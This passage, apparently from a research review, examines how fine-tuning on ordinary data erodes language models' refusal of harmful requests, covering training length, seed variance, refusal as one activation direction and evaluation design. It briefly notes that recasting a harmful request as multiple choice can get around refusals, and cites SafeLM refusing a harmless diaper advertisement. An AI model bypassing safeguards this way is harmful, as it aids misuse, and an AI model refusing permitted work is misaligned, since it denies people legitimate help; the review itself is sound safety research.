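This could help explain why studies disagree about the effect of longer training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harm usually rose in the first one or two passes and then fell, and by the last pass both 8B models were close to their parents' level. Qi and colleagues saw a smaller fall in harm in GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on Alpaca, from 31.8% after one pass to 23.0% after five. But Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that harm rose or stayed level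 with further training. They used SORRY-Bench's judge, a learning rate a tenth as high and batches four times as large. Their training may have stopped before any recovery began, or their judge may have missed the recovery.

Nobody has yet explained why harm falls again. The model may really be refusing again, or harm may fall only because replies get shorter or more like the training answers. Either way, a study that stops after one pass may be measuring safety near its lowest point, while a developer who keeps training for the best accuracy will usually release a later version.

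Fraser and colleagues also measured how much a safety score varies by chance. They trained 150 versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, including repeats that differed only in the random seed, and tested each with 440 SORRY-Bench prompts. They sampled replies at temperature 0, which removes chance from the sampling, and at 0.7. In the most extreme case, Llama versions trained on the same data for the same time complied with between 73% and 82% of the prompts. This difference of about 40 prompts reflects chance in both training and sampling. The higher temperature raised Llama's average compliance rate but made no clear difference to Mistral's.

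(Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the links in their paper lead to the pretrained versions. If they used those, their results say little about the loss of safety training.)

Chance variation of this size can't explain the 69-point rise that Guo and colleagues found in Llama after 100 examples. It could easily explain smaller effects, and ten of the 16 changes in the table from Vishnubhotla and colleagues are under 3 points.

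### One decision, many prompts

A thousand exam questions test many separate facts, but a thousand harmful requests mostly test one decision, whether to refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traces this decision to one direction in a model's activations. It also gives a continuous score for how close a model is to refusing a prompt,

log [P/(1 − P)],

where P is the probability that the reply begins with a token typical of refusals. In a simplified picture, the model refuses when the score is above zero.

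If these scores follow a bell curve across harmful prompts, with mean m and standard deviation σ, the refusal rate is Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Llama's starting rate of 93.8% would then put the mean 1.54 standard deviations above zero. Lowering every score by 1.1 standard deviations through fine-tuning would reduce the refusal rate to 67%. Lowering them by 2.2 would reduce it to about 25%, close to what Guo and colleagues measured after fine-tuning on 100 examples.

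Suppose instead that fine-tuning moves each score up or down at random, independently of the others. The refusal rate would drift toward 50% but not below it, so a drop to 25% requires a shift that many prompts share. Facts are more like the random case. Each has its own margin over the wrong answers, so the model loses them one by one, starting with those with the smallest margins. Refusal could therefore collapse within 25 updates while an exam score declines more gradually.

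This argument applies beyond safety. Replying in the user's language is also one decision applied to many prompts, and the nutrition models that Tang's group trained almost completely stopped doing it. Models can also fail on many facts at once, as in the reversible collapse that Palit's group studied.

Refusal is also less unified than a common shift alone would suggest. Yu and colleagues searched pretrained models for small sets of neurons that could produce refusals on their own, and found sets containing under 1% of the candidate neurons. Repeated searches of the same model found sets that overlapped by only 26% on average, so a model seems to have several ways to produce a refusal. The search trained each set to refuse harmful prompts, so a set that refused everything would also have passed. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports that a model can stay within a limit on average safety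 loss and still get worse on a substantial share of individual prompts. A common shift probably accounts for much of the change, with some prompts affected much more than others.

### What a fair comparison would need

The most important change would be to compare abilities that the model learned at the same time and from the same number of examples. Researchers could teach a model to refuse harmful requests, recall facts about invented people, and decline questions about gardening, then fine-tune it on ordinary harmless data. If both kinds of refusal disappeared equally fast while the facts survived, recently learned rules about when to decline would be fragile, whatever their topic. If only the refusals of harmful requests disappeared, safety itself would be harder to keep than the other abilities.

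Models can also learn safety much earlier. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) trained models to reflect on safety during pretraining, which lowered the attack success rate before any fine-tuning from 9.9% to 2.9% in one version and 1.0% in another. Putting such models through the training that Guo and colleagues used would show whether safety learned early lasts as well as knowledge learned early.

Evaluators should test each ability, including factual recall and safety, with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. A multiple-choice safety question can ask the model to choose between a refusal and a harmful answer. Evaluators also have to test the parent model in both formats, because turning a harmful request into a multiple-choice question can itself get around refusals, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out. They should put incoherent replies in a separate category, neither safe nor harmful.

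The safety test should mix harmful prompts with harmless ones that resemble them, as Dhoka's group did, and report the results for each kind separately. Otherwise an overcautious model looks safe. *Beyond Safe Data* gives the example of SafeLM, an earlier model whose pretraining included safety training, which refused to help with an advertisement for diapers.

Training settings need equal care, because the best settings for capability may not be the best for safety. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Alpaca with batches of 64, the rate of highly harmful replies was 15.8% at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 31.5% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. With batches of 16, the rates rose to 23.6% and 46.4%. Smaller batches were therefore worse for safety, but Joshi and colleagues got good results for general capability from small batches at low learning rates. *DataRx* (2026) reports that higher learning rates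 generally gave better accuracy on the new task, and that Mistral lost a lot of safety even at 2 × 10⁻⁵. A fair test would compare runs that learned the new task equally well, over a range of learning rates and batch sizes and with several random seeds, and would plot safety retention against capability retention for every run.

Finally, the comparison should cover other aspects of safety besides refusal. Fraser and colleagues scored the toxicity of the models' replies when they complied with requests for hate speech. Training on Dolly raised the average and maximum toxicity for Mistral. Llama's toxicity changed much less, although it complied more often. When asked for insults to use on a relative, the fine-tuned Llama wrote a harmless remark about the economy, with a toxicity score of 0.04 out of 1, while Mistral wrote a list of insults that scored 0.90. The compliance judge marked both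 replies as equally unsafe. Abro and Tahir found that fine-tuning also made Llama's replies more harmful when it did not refuse. Truthfulness and the protection of private data need their own tests, with the parent model's score reported for each.
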